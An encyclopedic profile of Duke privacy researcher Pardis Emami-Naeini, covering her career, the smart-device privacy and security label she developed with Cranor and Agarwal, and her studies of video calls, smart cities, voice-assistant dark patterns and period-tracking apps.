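# Pardis Emami-Naeini: Career and Research in Usable Privacy and Security

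## Education, appointments, lab and honors

Pardis Emami-Naeini is an assistant professor of computer science at Duke University. She works in usable privacy and security, the study of how people understand and use privacy and security protections and how to design ones they can use. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, she worked with Lorrie Cranor and Yuvraj Agarwal to develop a privacy and security label for smart devices, such as internet-connected cameras, speakers and thermostats. The label, which resembles the nutrition label on food, remains her best-known work. At Duke she has also studied period-tracking apps, virtual reality and AI chatbots.

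Passwords are a common example of a protection that works in principle but that people cannot use as intended. The standard advice is to choose a long, random, different password for every account. Hardly anyone can remember dozens of those, so people pick short ones or use the same one everywhere. A thief who steals customers' passwords from a careless online shop can then try them at the bank. A lab at Carleton University in Canada that studies passwords, among other things, describes the aim of usable security as protecting people better "while asking them to do less." Researchers in the field examine the technology, but they also interview people, survey them and run experiments on them, using methods from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers.

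### Training

Emami-Naeini received her bachelor's degree in computer engineering from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran in 2015. In *Pardis Emami-Naeini*, a profile for Duke's computer science department, she told McDonald what drew her to privacy. She said that facial-recognition cameras are common in Iran and that people there assume someone is listening to their phone calls. She and her fellow students had a clear idea of what respect for their boundaries meant, she said, but repeatedly saw those boundaries violated, especially for women. She said she began to think much more about privacy after moving to the United States.

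In another account, the Duke Endowment's *A Conversation on Privacy, AI, and the Human Side of Technology*, an interview for the foundation's 2024 annual report, she recalled finding a professor at Carnegie Mellon who approached security from the human side, which was new to her. She did not name the professor, though the description fits Cranor. She began explaining the field with the old saying that people are often the weakest link. Her example was two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, in addition to a password. However secure the technology, someone who leaves that off or joins an unsafe network is no longer secure.

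Describing her surveys to the Duke Endowment, Emami-Naeini said that people do care about privacy and security, but that even those who care cannot find usable information. This suggests that the problem lies less in users' attitudes than in what companies let them see. It may also explain why her work focuses much more on information than on persuading people to be more careful.

Her two doctoral advisers have different specialties. Cranor directs CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's security and privacy institute, and its laboratory for usable privacy and security. In 2016 she was chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Agarwal builds systems that combine hardware and software. According to Foresight Institute's *Norm Hardy Prize Winners 2025*, his group works on smart buildings, energy efficiency and the Internet of Things (smart devices), and emphasizes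 deploying what it builds. Hundreds of thousands of people have used its systems for studying privacy on phones. Creating a label for smart devices takes both kinds of expertise, because someone has to determine what a device does with data and whether shoppers can understand that information.

She received a master's degree in societal computing in 2018 and a doctorate in computer science in 2020. A research summary in the University of Illinois' *Pardis Emami Naeini*, from her last years as a student, shows how her doctoral work moved toward the label. She began with the privacy assistant, a tool that would tell people which devices around them were collecting data and give them some control over it. To learn what people object to, she examined how their comfort with data collection varied with the type of data and its purpose. She then studied how social cues affect the decision to allow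 or refuse collection. Finally, she asked what buyers would want to know about a device and in what form. A label can give them this information while they can still choose a different device, whereas a privacy assistant helps people who already live or work among the devices.

Emami-Naeini did two summer internships in industry, at Intel in 2017 under Mohammad Reza Haghighat and in Microsoft's cryptography and privacy research group in 2019 under Kristin Lauter and Kim Laine. Laine was later one of her coauthors on a 2023 paper about public attitudes to smart cities.

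From 2020 to 2022 she was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington in Seattle with Tadayoshi Kohno and Franziska Roesner. Kohno, who left Washington in 2025 and is now at Georgetown University, looks for the risks in technologies before they become common. Kohno and colleagues published the first academic security analysis of a real wireless medical implant in 2008 and the first experimental security analyses of a modern car in 2010 and 2011, which included taking control of the car over a cellular connection. Kohno has also long studied particular groups rather than a generic "user", such as refugees, activists, patients, and guests in vacation rentals full of smart devices. Emami-Naeini later coauthored a 2024 paper on what rental hosts do about their guests' privacy. Roesner also works on security and privacy for ordinary users. Google Research's *Google Academic Research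 Award Program recipients* lists a recent project by Roesner and Julie Kientz on safety tools for families whose teenagers talk to AI companions.

Emami-Naeini wrote papers with one or both of them on manipulative design in voice assistants, gender stereotypes about computer security, and smart cities. These papers went well beyond the household devices she studied in her thesis. At Duke, she continued to ask how a technology affects a particular group.

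### Duke and the InSPIre Lab

She joined Duke in fall 2022, according to Duke Today's *Pardis Emami-Naeini* (2023). Her first year there overlapped with a research fellowship at Consumer Reports' Digital Lab. According to Duke University's *Pardis Emami-Naeini*, she has been an assistant professor of computer science and of electrical and computer engineering since 2022, and of public policy, in the Sanford School, since 2023.

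She told McDonald that she chose Duke because medicine, law, engineering and public policy are within walking distance of one another, and her three appointments match that reason. Her teaching also crosses disciplines. Each spring from 2024 to 2026 she taught Human-Centered Security and Privacy, which Duke University lists under computer science, engineering, information science and public policy. In the fall of 2024 and 2025 she taught a course on user research methods, the interviews and surveys used in her own papers.

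At Duke she directs the InSPIre Lab. According to Duke University, one of her aims there is to understand how people use AI and what risks they think they are taking. She told McDonald that her broader aim is to help people "protect themselves when they interact with emerging technologies," and she hopes to influence the design of those technologies and the policies that govern them. The university also reports that she has worked on security and privacy tools for consumers with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the federal agency that writes technical standards), Consumer Reports and the World Economic Forum.

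Three doctoral students appear repeatedly among her coauthors: Jiaxun "Jessie" Cao, Jabari Kwesi and Hiba Laabadli. Cao had already studied the security of shared virtual worlds as an undergraduate in media and arts at Duke Kunshan University in China, in *Understanding Social Virtual Reality Users’ Privacy and Security Attitudes, Concerns, and Strategies* (2024). Cao later led the lab's papers on period-tracking apps, with Laabadli, and on parents' views of virtual reality. Kwesi, who earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Duke before starting his doctorate there, studies how people's security and privacy concerns affect how they adopt new technologies. He led the lab's study of people who use general-purpose chatbots for mental health and co-led one about household robots with Henry Bell. Outside the lab's usual subjects, he has written about how computing students understand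 race and racial bias.

The students publish at the main conferences in both parent fields, such as the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. Emami-Naeini published the most papers in 2023, including three at the USENIX Security Symposium. One, written with Cranor and Agarwal, was about whether consumers would pay for security and privacy in smart devices. The other two were about people using such devices to abuse their partners or others they know.

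Her publicly documented funding is modest. Duke University lists one grant with her as principal investigator, from Oak Ridge Associated Universities, a consortium that runs research programs, for 2023 to 2024. The grant is for work on the transparency of security and privacy in internet-connected medical devices, which extends the idea behind the label to products whose failure could hurt someone. The other identifiable source is Google, which gave her a research award in 2024.

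Duke also lists Google LLC under external relationships, as a company with which she or a member of her immediate family has reported outside activities. Duke does not specify which of them the disclosure concerns, or whether the activity is employment, consulting or something else, so the entry does not establish that she works for Google or takes money from it. Duke's standard wording adds that its leadership can see the details and puts plans in place to manage conflicts of interest where appropriate. The disclosure is relevant because Google sells smart speakers and thermostats, makes an AI chatbot and runs an app store, and her research bears on how such companies should treat their customers' data. In the Duke Endowment interview, she said she hoped that Google's and Apple's app stores would start telling users what data AI products use for training.

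### Honors

Her earliest honors date from roughly her last year at Carnegie Mellon. She became a Rising Star in electrical engineering and computer science in October 2019, according to USENIX's *Pardis Emami-Naeini*. Rising Stars is a workshop that prepares promising graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for academic careers, so selection recognizes potential more than any one result. For 2019–2020 she held the CyLab Presidential Fellowship, which supports Carnegie Mellon doctoral students working on security and privacy. She also had a fellowship from UnifyID, an authentication company, as a student.

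Emami-Naeini received the title of Duke Science and Technology Scholar with her appointment in 2022. The title is part of Duke's effort to hire and support faculty in science and technology, which the Duke Endowment helps fund, so it marks her as a recruit the university particularly wanted.

Emami-Naeini received a Google Research Scholar Award in 2024 for a project to design a "dictionary" that would explain the terms on security and privacy labels. Google Research's *Research Scholar Program recipients* lists her among four recipients under "Privacy." The program supported early-career professors in fields relevant to Google. According to University of Illinois' *Four CS professors named 2024 Google Research Scholars* (2024), each award was an unrestricted gift of up to $60,000, paid to the university and meant for use within the academic year. "Unrestricted" means that Google attached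 no conditions to how the money was spent, so the gift is a weaker tie to the company than a research contract would be. Gardner (2025), in *Beyond the Research Scholar program*, put Google's total spending on the program at nearly $23 million over five years and announced a shift toward supporting the wider research community.

The honor most closely related to her main research is the 2025 Norm Hardy Prize for usable security. The Foresight Institute, a San Francisco nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, awards it for significant contributions to the field. Norm Hardy was a computer scientist who identified the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority. He also built KeyKOS, an operating system in which a program can access only what someone has expressly permitted. Hardy wanted systems that were secure from the ground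 up and that people could operate securely without special knowledge. The label for smart devices serves only the second goal, since it may help a buyer choose a safer camera but does not change the camera's security.

The Foresight Institute published two versions of the prize announcement, which list different winners. In its release of January 29, 2026, the Foresight Institute (2026) named Emami-Naeini as the sole winner and wrote that "she developed" the label with input from experts and consumers. In a second version, dated February 5 in Foresight Institute's *Pardis Emami-Naeini*, it named Cranor and Agarwal as winners alongside her and wrote that "the team" developed the label. Foresight gives no reason for the change. Both versions have some basis, since the label grew out of her doctoral research, and Cranor and Agarwal, who supervised that research, worked on it with her. The February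 version describes the work more fairly and is the one to cite for the prize.

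## The privacy and security label for smart devices

The label gives shoppers privacy and security information before they buy a smart device. Someone comparing two security cameras in a shop can read the price and picture quality off the boxes, but it is much harder to find out whether the manufacturer sells recordings or how long it will keep fixing security flaws.

### What bothers people, and what they shop for

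Emami-Naeini began by studying what kinds of data collection people object to. For a 2017 paper, she and six coauthors showed 1,007 people online short descriptions of connected devices collecting data, and varied the details. Her doctoral thesis, *Informing Privacy and Security Decision Making in an IoT World* (2020), summarizes the results. People were more comfortable with a device recording the room's temperature or their presence than their fingerprints, and more willing to allow collection in a library than at home. The purpose of the collection and how long the company kept the data also made a significant difference. All of these factors except where the data was collected later became entries on the label.

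For *Exploring How Privacy and Security Factor into IoT Device Purchase Behavior* (2019), Emami-Naeini, Dixon and colleagues interviewed 24 people who had bought at least one smart home device or wearable. The interviewers did not mention privacy or security until participants had described what they bought, why they bought it and what had worried them since. By then, about half had brought up privacy or security themselves. Only eight had considered either while comparing products, and those who looked for information found it difficult or impossible to get. Most of the others started to worry after the purchase, when they heard something from friends or in the news, or when a device behaved unexpectedly.

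When interviewees sorted cards by how much each factor influenced their purchases, privacy and security ranked just after features and price. This ranking is weak evidence because the researchers included cards for privacy and security even if the interviewee hadn't mentioned them, and the interview up to then had been almost entirely about those two topics. A follow-up survey of 200 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, is more informative because it compared products. On a scale from 1 (no influence) to 5 (a lot), security's influence averaged 4.03 for a camera, 3.47 for a thermostat and 2.52 for a toothbrush. The scores for privacy were similar, so a label probably matters more on some devices than on others.

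The interviewees also tried rough paper labels, and almost all found them easy to understand. Almost all said they would pay 10 to 30 percent more for a device that came with such information. They had nothing at stake when they said this, so Emami-Naeini and colleagues called for a study that would give people a reason to answer truthfully.

### Choosing what goes on the label

In *Ask the Experts* (2020), Emami-Naeini, Agarwal and colleagues ran a Delphi study to decide what the label should contain. In a Delphi study, experts answer in several rounds and see an anonymous summary of each other's reasons between rounds. Twenty-two privacy and security experts from companies, universities, government and nonprofits named 47 items in hour-long interviews. Seventeen of them then gave reasons for and against items, and 21 voted in a final survey. To keep the surveys short, the researchers showed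 each expert only a third of the list. About seven people voted on each item, and four made a majority, so the result is more a range of informed opinion than a consensus.

The experts wanted a layered label, with a short first layer on the package and a detailed second layer online. Majorities put 12 items on the first layer and 13 on the second. The experts agreed to include four others but disagreed about which layer to put them on, and they voted to leave out 17.

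The researchers overruled some of these votes. Most experts wanted the purpose of data collection on the second layer, because a full list of purposes would not fit on a box. The researchers moved it to the first layer because earlier studies had found that purpose was one of the things people cared about most. They dropped the warranty period because it has little to do with privacy or security. The experts had split over the names of companies that receive or buy the data, and some pointed out that these names change often and would be easier to update online. The researchers tried moving the names online, but returned them to the first layer after 8 of the 15 consumers who tested the label said they were among the most important information for their decision.

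Those 15 consumers compared boxes for two fictional security cameras and looked at the second layer on a mock shopping site. All understood the first layer. People without technical knowledge could not understand parts of the second, but they still wanted most of it there. One said he could ask on Reddit what an unfamiliar term meant. An expert gave another reason for including technical entries: "There is value in forcing the company to write a list down." The expert's example was open ports, the points at which a device accepts network connections. A company that has to list its open ports has an incentive to keep the number low, even if no shopper reads the list.

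Both groups liked the idea of star ratings, but the final design has none. No organization was rating a wide range of smart devices at the time, and some experts expected companies to soon learn how to get five stars for everything.

### One camera on both layers

Manufacturers can make the label with Carnegie Mellon University's *Label Generator*, a web form that produces both layers. This table uses the generator's fields, with invented values for a home security camera.

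| | First layer, on the box | Second layer, online |
|---|---|---|
| Security updates | Automatic, until January 1, 2030 | The same |
| Access control | Password | The same |
| Video | Used to run the camera; stored in the cloud in identifiable form | Recorded continuously; deleted from the cloud after 30 days |
| Other companies | Shared with a cloud provider; sold to no one | Shared continuously; not combined with data from other sources |
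| Technical security | No entry | Open ports, encryption, outside audits, how to report a flaw |
| Without internet | No entry | Records to a memory card but sends no alerts |

The first layer also gives the firmware version (the version of the device's built-in software), the date of its last update, the country of manufacture and a link to the second layer. A shopper who doesn't want identifiable video on a company's servers can reject this camera from the first layer alone. Someone who would accept that for a month, but not forever, has to scan the code to find out how long the company keeps the video.

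Fields that a manufacturer leaves blank can appear as "Not disclosed." This is better than an empty space because it at least shows shoppers that information is missing, but it also lets a company put the label on its box while revealing very little.

The generator also produces a version of the label that software can read. *An Informative Security and Privacy “Nutrition” Label for Internet of Things Devices* (Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, 2022) describes a phone app that uses this version to compare products side by side and warn about practices the shopper has chosen to avoid. The researchers also wrote a specification for every entry, drawing on more than 70 guidelines and standards, which mentioned each security item about 20 times on average but each privacy item only five times. The project's website, Carnegie Mellon University's *Security & Privacy Label*, invites manufacturers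 to be among the first to try the design, which anyone can use without charge or permission.

### Perceived risk and willingness to buy

Experts chose most of the label's entries, but they often judge risk differently from the public. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues therefore tested the entries one at a time on 1,371 people on Mechanical Turk (*Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers’ Risk Perception*, 2021). Each participant imagined buying a smart speaker or a smart light bulb, for themselves or as a gift, at a price within their budget. They saw three label entries, each with a plain explanation, and rated how each one changed the risk they saw in the device and their willingness to buy it. The experiment covered 16 kinds of entry, nearly all with one protective and one unprotective value.

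The results are odds ratios, meaning the odds of an event in one case divided by its odds in a comparison case. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. The comparison case here was an entry stating that the company collects data only to run and improve the device. The table gives some of the largest effects.

| Label entry | Odds ratio for perceived risk | Odds ratio for willingness to buy |
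|---|---|---|
| Data sold to third parties | 26.6 (higher risk) | 24.1 (less willing) |
| No control over who can use the device | 19.1 (higher risk) | 16.3 (less willing) |
| Data shared with no one | 50.9 (lower risk) | 18.5 (more willing) |
| No data kept in the cloud | 50.9 (lower risk) | 13.7 (more willing) |
| Multi-factor authentication | 45.6 (lower risk) | 8.3 (more willing) |

These numbers look so large partly because odds grow quickly as a chance approaches 100 percent. The comparison entry already had a 41 percent chance of raising perceived risk, since many participants did not believe that companies would stick to the stated purpose. Multiplying those odds by 26.6 gives selling data a chance of about 95 percent, which is about 2.3 times as high rather than 27 times.

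The thesis concludes more broadly from this experiment that label information changes how risky people think a device is more than it changes their willingness to buy it. The table supports this mainly for reassuring entries. Unprotective entries affected willingness to buy nearly as much as perceived risk. Emami-Naeini and colleagues state that the effect on risk was larger for every unprotective entry, but their figures contain two exceptions. Using data to make money had an odds ratio of 6.1 for higher risk and 8.9 for lower willingness to buy, and drawing additional conclusions about the user from the data also had a slightly larger effect on willingness to buy than on perceived risk. The two sets of ratios come from separate statistical models, so small differences between them do not mean much.

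Participants' explanations help explain the gap. Multi-factor authentication seemed safer to 89 percent of those who saw it. But it is a nuisance on a speaker the whole family uses, and one participant asked what would happen when a guest wanted to use the speaker. Others said they based their decision on price and features.

Security guidelines recommend fixing the most serious flaws within a month, but participants in the experiment took a one-month average as a bad sign, and most wanted fixes within days. The researchers advised leaving the average time to fix flaws off the label. They also recommended moving the entry on how long companies keep data to the first layer because of its strong effect, but the label generator still has it on the second.

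### What people would pay

Surveys that ask people whether they would pay more for privacy tend to overestimate what they would spend. Respondents do not have to pay anything, and they may want to look sensible or please the researcher. This problem affects the 2019 interviews and, to a lesser extent, the 2021 experiment.

In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues tried to give participants a reason to answer truthfully. They recruited people interested in buying a $60 smart speaker or smoke detector and offered them discount coupons. To measure the value of automatic updates, for example, they asked each participant to make a choice in each of six rows of a table, between a $35 coupon for the model without updates and a coupon for the model with them. The second coupon was worth $35 in the top row and fell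 by $5 a row to $10. Someone who chose updates when that coupon was worth $20, but not when it was worth $15, was willing to give up $15 for them but not $20. The researchers said they would pick one row at random and honor the choice in it, so anyone who exaggerated could end up with a worse deal than they wanted.

The deal was fictitious, since no labeled devices were on sale. The researchers told participants that they were doing market research with a major retailer on a forthcoming model, then afterwards explained the deception and paid each person $10. The method still depends on participants believing the story, and they were giving up part of a discount, which they may mind less than spending their own money.

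In the first phase, 130 people valued single improvements:

- They would pay about $13 more for a device that removes identifying details from data in the cloud.
- They would pay about $12 more for automatic security updates than for no updates.
- They would pay no more for multi-factor authentication than for a password, although they thought it was safer.
- They preferred cloud storage without identifying details to no cloud storage at all, by about $7.50, because they wanted the features that depend on it.

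In the second phase, 50 people compared complete labels covering five practices. They would pay about $38 more for the speaker with the best label than for the one with the worst, or 64 percent of the price. Interviewees in 2019 had named 10 to 30 percent. The figures differ partly because the interviewees were valuing having the information at all, while these participants were choosing between good and bad practices. The speakers were also identical apart from the label, and the researchers kept only people who had understood every entry. A shopper who also considers brand, sound quality and reviews would probably pay much less.

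Participants would pay about $23 less for the speaker with the worst label than for one with no label. Fifteen of the 50 said they assumed an unlabeled product was much like others on the market. Under a voluntary system, then, a company with bad practices does better by leaving the label off. In Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023), Emami-Naeini said, "We recommend having a mandatory security and privacy label."

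In *IoT Market Dynamics* (2024), a different group, Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues, found signs in real sales that devices sell better when they offer security and privacy at affordable prices and give the relevant information where people buy. They could not establish what caused the increase, and they did not test this label.

### Objections to the label

Participants in every round of the research objected that manufacturers fill in the label themselves and may lie. Emami-Naeini and colleagues reply that the Federal Trade Commission or state attorneys general would probably prosecute false claims on a label, as they do false claims in privacy policies. They also favor independent checks. Prosecution comes only after someone discovers the lie, and some questions, such as whether a device collects more data than it needs, call for an outside assessor from the start. The British government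 postponed a voluntary label because retailers would have struggled to verify what manufacturers wrote.

The label also costs money to produce and keep accurate. Emami-Naeini and colleagues cite estimates from $4,000 to as much as $700,000 for a large device company, and they say this burden needs careful study. The free generator reduces the design work, but someone still has to find out what the device does. Entries go out of date when the software changes or the company starts sharing data with a new partner. Printing the firmware version and its date on the box lets a shopper see which version the label describes. A box that has been on the shelf for a year still carries the old information, though, because only the online layer is easy to change.

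Shoppers may ignore or misread the label, which is perhaps the hardest objection to answer. Research on food labels has found that people use them more when they already know something about nutrition. The researchers answer that journalists and consumer groups can read the technical entries on the public's behalf, that shops could promote labeled products, and that an app can compare products. These ideas are reasonable, but the researchers' studies did not test any of them in a real shop.

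Misreading is easier to fix. In the 2023 study, people defined the entries before seeing an explanation, and 60 percent of the answers for "no access control" were wrong. Many people thought it meant that the manufacturer had no control over the device, which would be good news. It actually means that the owner cannot control who uses the device. More than half of the definitions of identifiable cloud storage were also wrong. People who defined the terms correctly would pay about $4 more for protection, but this does not prove that teaching the terms would have the same effect.

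In 2024, Google funded a "dictionary" of label terms. The researchers had planned a glossary for consumers as early as 2020. Based on their 2023 recommendations, a useful glossary would define each practice and explain what could go wrong without it. For example, a definition of "manual security updates" would mention that a device stays exposed if its owner forgets to install them.

### The label and US policy

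Governments were also working on labels while the researchers were developing theirs. Finland and Singapore introduced voluntary security labels. In a May 2021 executive order, the White House told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to set up a pilot labeling program for smart devices. In July 2023, the White House launched the U.S. Cyber Trust Mark, the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) voluntary security labeling program for consumer smart devices.

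The team's clearest documented contacts with the White House were through Agarwal. He presented the team's research at a White House summit in October 2022, and Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Presents Internet of Things Privacy and Security Research* lists Emami-Naeini as a coauthor of the overview paper on the label. According to the university's *CyLab Presents at White House’s Launch of New IoT Cybersecurity Labeling System*, he also represented Carnegie Mellon and shared its research at the 2023 launch of the FCC's program. The Federal Trade Commission has posted the 2021 experiment by Emami-Naeini and colleagues with the documents for its public events. Emami-Naeini has also worked with NIST on consumer tools, and the 2023 paper comments on NIST's labeling proposal.

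These contacts show that officials had the chance to learn from the research, but not that any agency took a particular rule from it. Awards and funders' profiles are even weaker evidence of influence. The Norm Hardy Prize honors the label, and NSF's *Pioneering research in IoT device privacy and security* credits Agarwal, Emami-Naeini and Cranor with proposing it, but neither establishes that the label shaped the Cyber Trust Mark.

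Like the Carnegie Mellon label, the federal mark pairs a simple symbol on the product with a code that leads to details online. The mark certifies that a product meets a security standard, after testing by an accredited laboratory. The Carnegie Mellon label also covers privacy, and it describes what a product does, good or bad, and leaves the judgment to the buyer. A camera could qualify for the federal mark even if its manufacturer sold data about the camera's owners, the practice that most alarmed participants in the 2021 experiment.

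The FCC adopted rules for the mark in March 2024 and chose UL Solutions, a product-testing company, as lead administrator that December. UL Solutions withdrew from the role in December 2025, before the mark appeared on products in shops.

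## Studies of video calls, voice assistants, cities, period trackers and virtual reality

Emami-Naeini also studied settings where people can't avoid a technology by choosing another product, as a shopper can when they dislike what a camera's label discloses. Examples include a workplace where the manager wants everyone visible on Zoom and a street with sensors on its lampposts. She began this work at the University of Washington with Kohno and Roesner, and continued it at Duke with her own students.

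### From interviews to recommendations

Her research on a technology usually begins with semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer asks prepared questions but can follow up on what the participant raises. She and her coauthors then survey a larger group to measure how common the interviewees' views are, and use the results to recommend changes to designers and lawmakers. Her study of smart cities followed this sequence. In the other projects, the researchers either did only interviews or started from earlier work or a brainstorming session instead.

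Interviews are good for finding worries the researchers had not thought of, and the reasons for them, but interviewing 20 people cannot show how common a worry is. Surveys can, at least among the kind of people who answer them. Emami-Naeini often uses vignettes, short descriptions of an imaginary situation. Each participant reads a randomly chosen version, so the researchers can tell how much each detail changes people's answers, but not what the same people would do in real life. Her survey participants in these studies came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research and whose users are not representative of the public.

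The recommendations are the least certain part. They are the researchers' judgment of what would help, and nobody built and tested the recommended designs in these studies.

### Webcams and streetlamps

Covering a webcam when it is not in use, as security experts often advise, is little help to someone whose boss wants the camera on. Emami-Naeini and three coauthors at Washington, Tiona Francisco, Kohno and Roesner, surveyed 220 people in May 2020, when many of them had just started working or studying from home. They published the results in *Understanding Privacy Attitudes and Concerns Towards Remote Communications During the COVID-19 Pandemic* at the 2021 Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security.

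The survey covered work, classes and calls with friends and family, and asked open-ended questions that did not mention privacy. When people explained why they used a particular tool, 70 of 146 indicated that their employer had chosen it for work, and 64 of 107 that a teacher or school had chosen it for classes. Of 101 people who discussed webcams at work, 73 said their employer expected them to turn the camera on. The researchers did not ask directly whether people had a choice, so the true shares may be higher.

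Participants did not always mind having no choice about being on camera, and they seem to have cared more about who was watching than about whether they had agreed to it. On personal calls, 134 of 208 felt that others expected to see them, but none seemed uncomfortable with this. At work, 21 of the 101 disliked having the camera on and 16 liked it, including one who had successfully campaigned for compulsory video.

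Emami-Naeini and colleagues also treated privacy from people on the call and privacy from people at home as separate concerns. On personal calls, participants mostly worried about their household overhearing them, while at work and in classes they worried about both groups. Participants who lived with more adults were less comfortable with their tools and locations. The researchers recommended that employers and schools adopt flexible camera policies and explain them. The main limitation is the sample, since 62 percent of participants were under 30 and they answered so early in the pandemic that their objections may have faded as video calls became routine.

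People have even less say over sensors in public places. A smart city manages its services using data from sensors such as air-quality monitors, cameras and gunshot detectors. In San Diego, police used video from "smart" streetlights for months before the city council or the public knew. Emami-Naeini, Breda and colleagues asked residents what they thought of such projects for the CHI paper *Understanding People's Concerns and Attitudes Toward Smart Cities* (2023). Her six co-authors, who included Kohno and Roesner, were from the University of Washington, Microsoft Research and TikTok.

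In March 2021, the researchers interviewed 21 people from Seattle neighborhoods that the city considered underserved and had prioritized for new sensors. Fourteen had never heard the term "smart city." The researchers then surveyed 348 people across the United States. Both groups imagined walking down their own street and seeing a streetlamp with sensors. The scenario had 32 versions, which varied in what the sensors recorded, who could see the data and whether the data was kept for one day or forever.

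Survey participants' concern depended most on what the sensors recorded. Compared with air quality, the odds that a participant would be more concerned were 12 times as high for live video, 5 times as high for a count of passersby and 3 times as high for gunshots. Keeping data forever rather than for a day multiplied the odds by only 1.4, whereas the length of storage had a strong effect in the label research. One reason is that people saw a use for some of the city's data. Of the 348 participants, 192 wanted air-quality readings kept for longer than a day, and some thought video was useless if nobody could go back to it after a crime.

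Monitoring air quality raised almost no privacy concerns, but it did raise concerns about fairness. Some participants feared that insurers would charge more in polluted, poorer neighborhoods. Others expected gunshot detectors to bring more police into Black neighborhoods, sometimes because of false alarms. Survey participants with lower incomes were more concerned about such ethical problems than those with higher incomes, but no more concerned about privacy.

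Every interviewee could name a benefit and a harm for each scenario, but 49 survey participants could not for some of theirs. Emami-Naeini and colleagues think this is because the interviewees had experienced the problems that the sensors were meant to address. But the format may explain part of the difference, since the interviewees talked to a researcher for about an hour and the survey took 14 minutes. The income result is better evidence because it compares people who answered the same survey. Its main weakness is that the participants were mostly young and white.

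The researchers advised cities to make sensors easy to see, consult residents from the planning stage and let people choose which data collection they are told about. The last idea comes from the privacy assistant in her doctoral work. Emami-Naeini told StateScoop, a news site about state and local government technology, that cities need to accommodate people's concerns even where they welcome innovation. Alsarih et al. (2026) have since interviewed smart-city residents in Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, two countries with different political structures and attitudes to public authority.

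### Voice assistants that steer their users

A voice assistant can give its owner a choice but make one option harder to take. Designers use the terms "deceptive design" and "dark pattern" for an interface that leads people toward something that benefits the company, whether or not anyone intended it. *Exploring Deceptive Design Patterns in Voice Interfaces* (Owens, Gunawan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an Amazon smart speaker that let new users join Prime by voice but required them to visit a website to cancel.

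Kentrell Owens led the study at Washington with Emami-Naeini, Kohno and Roesner, and with Johanna Gunawan and David Choffnes of Northeastern University. They presented it at the European Symposium on Usable Security. The researchers, who had studied deceptive design or related problems, began by brainstorming how speech differs from a screen. Listeners cannot skip past an offer to reach the option they want, for example, and they have no menu of possible commands. An app from another company may speak in the assistant's voice. The assistant can also say one option more quietly than another.

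In May 2022, the researchers surveyed 93 smart-speaker users in the United States. They asked each participant to act out 3 of 12 scenarios by reading the user's lines aloud and playing recordings of the assistant's replies. The researchers considered six of the 12 scenarios deceptive.

| What the assistant does | Share who called it problematic |
|---|---|
| Suggests new apps when asked which ones are installed | 71% |
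| Offers its own forecast when asked to open a weather app | 52% |
| Sends the user to a website to cancel a subscription | 39% |
| Lowers its voice when explaining how to cancel | 38% |
| Opens a different app with a similar name | 35% |
| Plays a notification sound, so that the user asks about it | 8% |

Participants rated the deceptive scenarios as problematic 41 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the other scenarios. Some missed the deception. Others noticed it but thought it was normal, or did not seem to realize that the assistant could work differently. One participant, told to cancel on a website, called the reply helpful because it explained how to cancel.

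The researchers' labels may also have been too broad. Three-quarters of the people who heard the notification sound had no problem with it, and they may have been right. The evidence about volume is also weak. Participants called the cancellation message problematic 38 percent of the time when the assistant lowered its voice and 25 percent when it did not, but so few people heard each version that the difference is about three people. *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025), a later study of synthetic female voices in Mandarin, focuses on the sound of the voice, which earlier research had mostly neglected in favor of the words.

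Twenty-two of the 93 participants recalled a voice assistant trying to trick or manipulate them, often by suggesting purchases or subscriptions. This count does not measure how common deceptive design is, because participants often failed to recognize it in the survey. Owens and colleagues asked regulators to consider voice explicitly in their rules on dark patterns. They also advised designers to check for harmful effects even when they mean well, because some of the problems come from the limits of speech.

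### Period trackers and headsets

In June 2022, the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, ending the constitutional right to abortion, and many states banned the procedure. Period-tracking apps store information that could reveal a pregnancy or an abortion. HIPAA, a US law, protects health information held by health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, but it does not cover the data these apps collect.

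In *I Deleted It After the Overturn of Roe v. Wade*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2024) surveyed 183 American women about period-tracking apps. About half lived in states that banned abortion and half in states that allowed it at any stage of pregnancy. Each woman read four vignettes about an app, which differed in what data the app collected, where the data was stored, who received it and whether the user could delete it or opt out of sharing. Cao and Laabadli, doctoral students in Emami-Naeini's lab, wrote the CHI paper with her, Chase Mathis and Rebecca Stern, all at Duke.

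Concern depended most on who received the data. Compared with an app that shared nothing, the odds of greater concern were 93 times as high when the police had access, 27 times as high for advertisers and 7 times as high for health-care providers. Letting users delete their data cut the odds by 92 percent for an app that shared nothing. Cao and colleagues write that this option no longer reduced concern when the police had access, but their estimates suggest that it still cut the odds by about half. They do not report how uncertain that combined figure is.

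Whether the app stored data on the phone or in the cloud made no clear difference. It probably should have, because a company cannot hand over records that never leave the user's phone. Participants worried less about online searches and messages than about the apps, although prosecutors have relied more on searches and messages. In 2022, for example, a Nebraska police officer used Facebook messages to investigate an alleged illegal abortion.

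Few women in the survey had done what the quotation in the paper's title describes. Only 5 of the 183 said they had stopped using an app or switched to another because of the ruling, although about half the sample had tracked their periods with apps. In an earlier interview study by McDonald and Andalibi, nearly all of the 15 participants had deleted theirs. The two samples differ, but the contrast shows why a striking pattern in interviews should be checked with a survey. According to Public Health Post's *Period Apps After Dobbs*, the share of American women who used a period-tracking app rose from 37 to 45 percent after the ruling.

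When explaining their concerns about the vignettes, 14 of the 183 survey participants mentioned the ruling. When the researchers later asked about it directly, 110 said it had affected their concerns about period-tracking apps. Some had never considered the connection before, so the second figure partly reflects a connection the survey had just brought to mind.

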